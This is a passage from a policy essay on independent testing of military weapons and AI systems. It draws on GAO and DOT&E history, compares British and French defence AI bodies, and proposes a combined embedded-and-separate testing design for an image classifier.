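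But the test results did lead the Army to move the Bradley's ammunition, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) reports that by 1990 the Army's improvements included extra armour and liners to protect the crew from flying debris inside the turret. These fixes came late. A 1986 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, complained that the Army would finish combat testing only after acquiring nearly all of its 6,882 Bradleys.

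Congress responded with a law requiring realistic live-fire tests before a new combat vehicle or aircraft could go beyond low-rate production. The Secretary could waive the tests only by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. In 1994 Congress moved live-fire oversight to DOT&E.

Burton could challenge the Army without a fully independent office because his superiors were outside the service that wanted the vehicle. He worked in Research and Engineering, the organisation that now includes the CDAO. A tester there who objected to a CDAO product today would not have that advantage, because Michael is responsible for both the tester and the product.

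### What independence changed

For its 1997 report, GAO studied 13 weapon systems to see what difference DOT&E made. In at least eight of them, DOT&E secured more or broader testing than the services had wanted. One was the Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile. The Army had made over 50 design changes since the missile's 1993 operational test, and thought technical tests were enough to justify full production. DOT&E insisted on another operational test and had soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army replaced.

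In five cases, DOT&E interpreted the results differently from the service. One case involved Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that watches ground targets. When hills blocked its view, the Air Force's testers wanted to record "nothing significant to report", and DOT&E objected because the aircraft couldn't see anything. A classifier that reports no targets because haze hid them gives an analyst the same false reassurance.

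DOT&E had less influence over what went into production, though its independence got one unsafe tank repaired. The department approved full production of Joint STARS after the system had met 18 of 71 performance criteria. It also approved the M1A2 tank, which DOT&E had found unsuitable because the turret moved without a command and a machine gun could fire by accident. The Army thought more testing was unnecessary, but DOT&E persuaded the Secretary to require it. Some faults reappeared in 1995, and testers could not confirm that the safety problems were fixed until after another round of tests that began in 1996.

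GAO chose the 13 systems by judgement, so they may not be typical. It also couldn't measure DOT&E's deterrent effect. If the Navy planned a tougher test because it knew DOT&E would read the plan, GAO would have found no disagreement.

### Does testing delay programmes?

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers 115 programmes that had fallen at least six months behind. Most had several causes of delay:

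| Cause | Programmes affected |
|---|---|
| Performance problems found in testing | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Problems in conducting the tests | 26 |

In this account, testing mostly reveals delays that a faulty design has already made necessary. Problems in conducting tests were never the only cause of a delay, but they did add to delays, especially in the Navy, where they affected 16 of 43 programmes. Ships or practice targets were often unavailable when testers needed them.

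DOT&E was judging its own work, and its choice of categories may have favored it. No category was specifically for time spent waiting for DOT&E to approve a test plan. A four-month wait could have been counted under management problems, or left out if the total delay was less than six months.

GAO's later review is more independent. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the armed services which of the 454 programmes DOT&E oversaw had had significant disputes with it over five years. They named 42. GAO examined ten of the most serious cases and found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in every one. Seven of the disputes had limited effects on cost and schedule, but the other three were expensive or threatened long delays.

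In one of the three, DOT&E wanted to fire missiles at an unmanned ship carrying a new destroyer's radar and combat system, because some tests would be too dangerous with a crew aboard. This would cost an extra $320 million to $470 million, although DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. In another, DOT&E wanted to set off an explosive charge underwater near an aircraft carrier before its first deployment, which could delay that deployment by one to six months. The Navy had wanted to wait for the next carrier, five to seven years later.

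Service officials also complained about slow approvals. DOT&E approved 620 test documents in those five years and formally rejected only 14, but a plan can be delayed for a long time without being rejected. DOT&E's action officers sometimes agreed to a plan that their superiors then turned down. A programme manager with a deadline might have accepted a test he thought excessive, and the services might not have counted that as a dispute.

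These studies are a poor guide to software. A three-week delay hardly matters for an aircraft carrier, but under Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models, three weeks waiting for a signature would leave nine days for everything else. Defenders of DOT&E can fairly say that testing seldom delayed weapons, but they would need new evidence to say the same about AI models.

A delayed decision also doesn't always keep a weapon away from the troops. The longest delay in DOT&E's study was at least 15 years, for an upgraded Patriot air-defence missile that had missed some of its main requirements in a 2002 test. The Army kept buying the missiles in two-year batches without a decision on full production. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units performed well against simple Iraqi missiles but shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen.

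### Britain: one hub, many responsible officers

Britain and France both have central defence AI bodies, so their arrangements are closer to the CDAO's, although less is known about their results.

Britain's Defence AI Centre combines promotion, support and development, much as the CDAO does. Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) lists the centre's aims as championing AI, helping local teams adopt it through common services and expertise, and delivering AI projects.

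Britain has been consolidating too. According to the UK Ministry of Defence (2025), the centre belongs to its Digital Function, which is now part of the National Armaments Director Group. This group puts acquisition, science, innovation and support under one leadership to deliver equipment "faster and more efficiently".

A separate organisation, UK Defence Innovation, began work on 1 July 2025. The ministerial statement *Defence Reform* (UK Parliament, 2025) gives it a protected budget of £400 million a year and makes it the ministry's focal point for innovation. It absorbed several older units, including the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), whose announcement, *A new era for defence innovation*, describes the mission as accelerating innovation. *Same, Same but Different?* (2025), from the London think tank RUSI, notes that the ministry has set up such bodies before and argues that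 this one needs resources and a change of culture to do better. None of these aims involves judging whether a finished system is good enough to field.

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for AI in a directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers ethics, quality, safety, security and assurance over the whole life of an AI system. Its cover note calls for adopting AI "at pace" while assuring Parliament and the public that the ministry is doing so safely and responsibly.

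Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles, according to the UK Defence Journal. If the British Army wanted the drone-video classifier, the Army's own officer would oversee the classifier's compliance. That officer would be independent of the Defence AI Centre but not of the Army. It is unclear whether the officer could stop the Army from fielding the classifier.

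The centre promotes AI and also helps explain the rules. In 2026 it published a handbook that, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence that it works. As with the CDAO's test frameworks, the advantage is that the writers understand AI, and the risk is that they work for an office that wants more of it.

Money is a concern in Britain as well. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the point that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for technical assurance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties that remain in putting the directive into effect.

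Britain also has military safety regulators, grouped in the Defence Safety Authority, outside the teams that buy equipment. They focus mainly on accidents, so they would clearly be interested in software that flies a drone, but probably less interested in a classifier that overlooks trucks, even though that mistake could also get soldiers killed.

### France: builders and testers as neighbours

France created AMIAD, its ministerial agency for defence AI, by decree in April 2024. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) places the agency directly under the minister, even higher than the CDAO was in 2022. AMIAD's slide presentation *Journée IA et Défense* (2024) sums up the agency's mission as putting AI into production.

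The French agency AMIAD builds and deploys AI for the armed forces, according to its job notice *Responsable conduite de projet IA et data*. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, states that the agency is meant to lead the ministry's AI policy. It also manages the ministry's agreement with the French AI company Mistral, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). Like the CDAO, it therefore makes policy, develops AI and manages access to commercial models.

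The procurement agency, the DGA, has most of the state's testing capacity. Its head told parliament that it had about 10,000 staff and ten test centres, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition d'Emmanuel Chiva* (2022). One of the DGA's technical centres is in Bruz, Brittany, where AMIAD also has a site. The centre's director answers to the DGA's head of engineering, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Instruction N° 79 ARM DGA MI du 09 juillet 2025* (2025).

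AMIAD's engineers and the DGA's experts can therefore work near each other without sharing an immediate boss. If AMIAD built the classifier, a DGA engineer could try it on winter footage that week without depending on AMIAD's director for a promotion. But it is unclear whether the DGA formally tests and accepts software that AMIAD builds. The DGA isn't always neutral either, since it buys the armed forces' weapons and has to deliver them.

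According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' announcement, *Le ministère des Armées se dote d'une plateforme d'IA générative multiservices*, a data and AI centre in the ministry's administrative branch developed the chatbot platform GenIAl.intradef with the joint staff and the DGA. AMIAD and other digital agencies helped bring it into service. The ministry tried it out for several months and then released it gradually, whereas Hegseth told everyone to start using GenAI.mil on the day it opened. A trial gives users time to discover a bad default setting before the whole ministry depends on the platform, though it doesn't prove that anyone measured the error rate.

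### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions about a tester's independence to these cases.

| Tester | Reporting line | Power to stop fielding | Staff and money | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, on the Bradley | Research and Engineering, outside the Army | The Secretary's office approved test plans; Burton had no evident power over production | The Army ran the tests | Testified to a House subcommittee |
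| DOT&E in the 1990s | The Secretary, outside the acquisition offices | Could refuse a test plan but not stop production | Had its own staff, but programmes paid for most tests | Reported directly to Congress |
| British Responsible AI officers | Apparently their own part of the ministry | Unclear | Probably their own part of the ministry | The ministry publishes a joint report |
| DGA's centre in Bruz | DGA's head of engineering | Unclear for AMIAD's software | DGA | Unclear |

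The American cases suggest that independence affects what testers examine and what engineers repair more than whether production goes ahead. They also show that a formally independent testing office needs enough staff to do its work. Between 1990 and 1997, DOT&E's authorised staff for operational testing fell from 48 to 41 while its oversight list grew from 186 programmes to 219. The 2025 cuts made this old imbalance much worse.

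This pattern can't be confirmed from the European cases, because most test results are secret and both countries' arrangements are new. The American cases also depended heavily on the people involved, and the dispute might never have happened if a less stubborn colonel had held Burton's job. A proper comparison would follow similar AI systems through both kinds of testing, but no such study appears to exist.

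### Embedded testers, separate testers or both

The first argument for embedding testers with developers is that problems are easier to fix when they are found early. Moving the Bradley's ammunition on a drawing, for example, would have been easier than moving it in a finished vehicle. In 1986 a presidential commission on defence management, chaired by David Packard, found that developmental and operational testing were "too divorced" and that operational testing came too late.

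Embedding also makes better use of scarce experts. AMIAD planned to have 300 staff by 2026. A ministry that split a group of that size between building and testing might end up with two teams, each too small to do its job well. Separate testers may also have too many programmes to follow closely. DOT&E's staff told GAO that they couldn't attend all the meetings of the programme teams they had joined in the 1990s.

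But one DOT&E officer described being the only person to disagree at one of those meetings, in a room of 30 people trying to reach consensus. The department's inspector general recommended that DOT&E's representatives attend without a vote, to keep their independence. The inspector general also found that 4 of 15 systems had gone into operational testing before they were ready, because officials kept to the schedule. A tester who belongs to the team may find it hard to ask for more time.

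The usual argument for separate testers is that they can report bad news without fearing for their careers. They can also help embedded testers do the same. Nearly all the service testers GAO interviewed wanted an independent office above them, even those who complained about DOT&E's demands. They said it was easier to take a position that acquisition officials disliked when DOT&E separately backed them.

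But a separate tester who reports to Congress can make developers secretive. In its 2015 review, GAO observed that programmes can avoid scrutiny by postponing difficult tests or being less open about results. If every early failure of the classifier might appear in a public report, its developers would have a reason to delay testing it on snow for as long as they could.

A design with both kinds of tester would treat early and final results differently. DOT&E has moved in this direction before, when one of its directors planned to coordinate developmental and operational testing more closely while still writing independent assessments from all credible data. For the classifier, it might work like this:

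1. Embedded testers work with the engineers every week. They share faults at once, and nobody outside the programme publishes these early results.
2. A separate office with its own budget holds the independent test set, with footage of snow, haze and camouflage.
3. Before release, the separate office runs the model on that footage and tells the developers how it did in each condition, without handing over the frames. It has a fixed deadline, perhaps ten working days, so that a slow approval can't become a hidden veto.
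4. If the model fails, the official in charge can still field it, but must sign a statement of the reasons, which goes to Congress with the test result.

The last step borrows from the waiver rule in the live-fire law of the 1980s. It leaves the decision with someone who can weigh the classifier's faults against the danger of waiting. The ten-day deadline leaves enough time to run a model on stored footage but not to organise a trial with analysts, so embedded and separate testers would have to plan that trial together months earlier.

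Retrained versions could go through the same process quickly, since the footage and the scoring software would already exist. The separate office would have to add new footage from time to time, or developers would gradually learn from repeated scores which changes improve results on the hidden test. This would take a small group of people who understand image classifiers and don't work for the programme, and DOT&E may have trouble finding them after the 2025 cuts.
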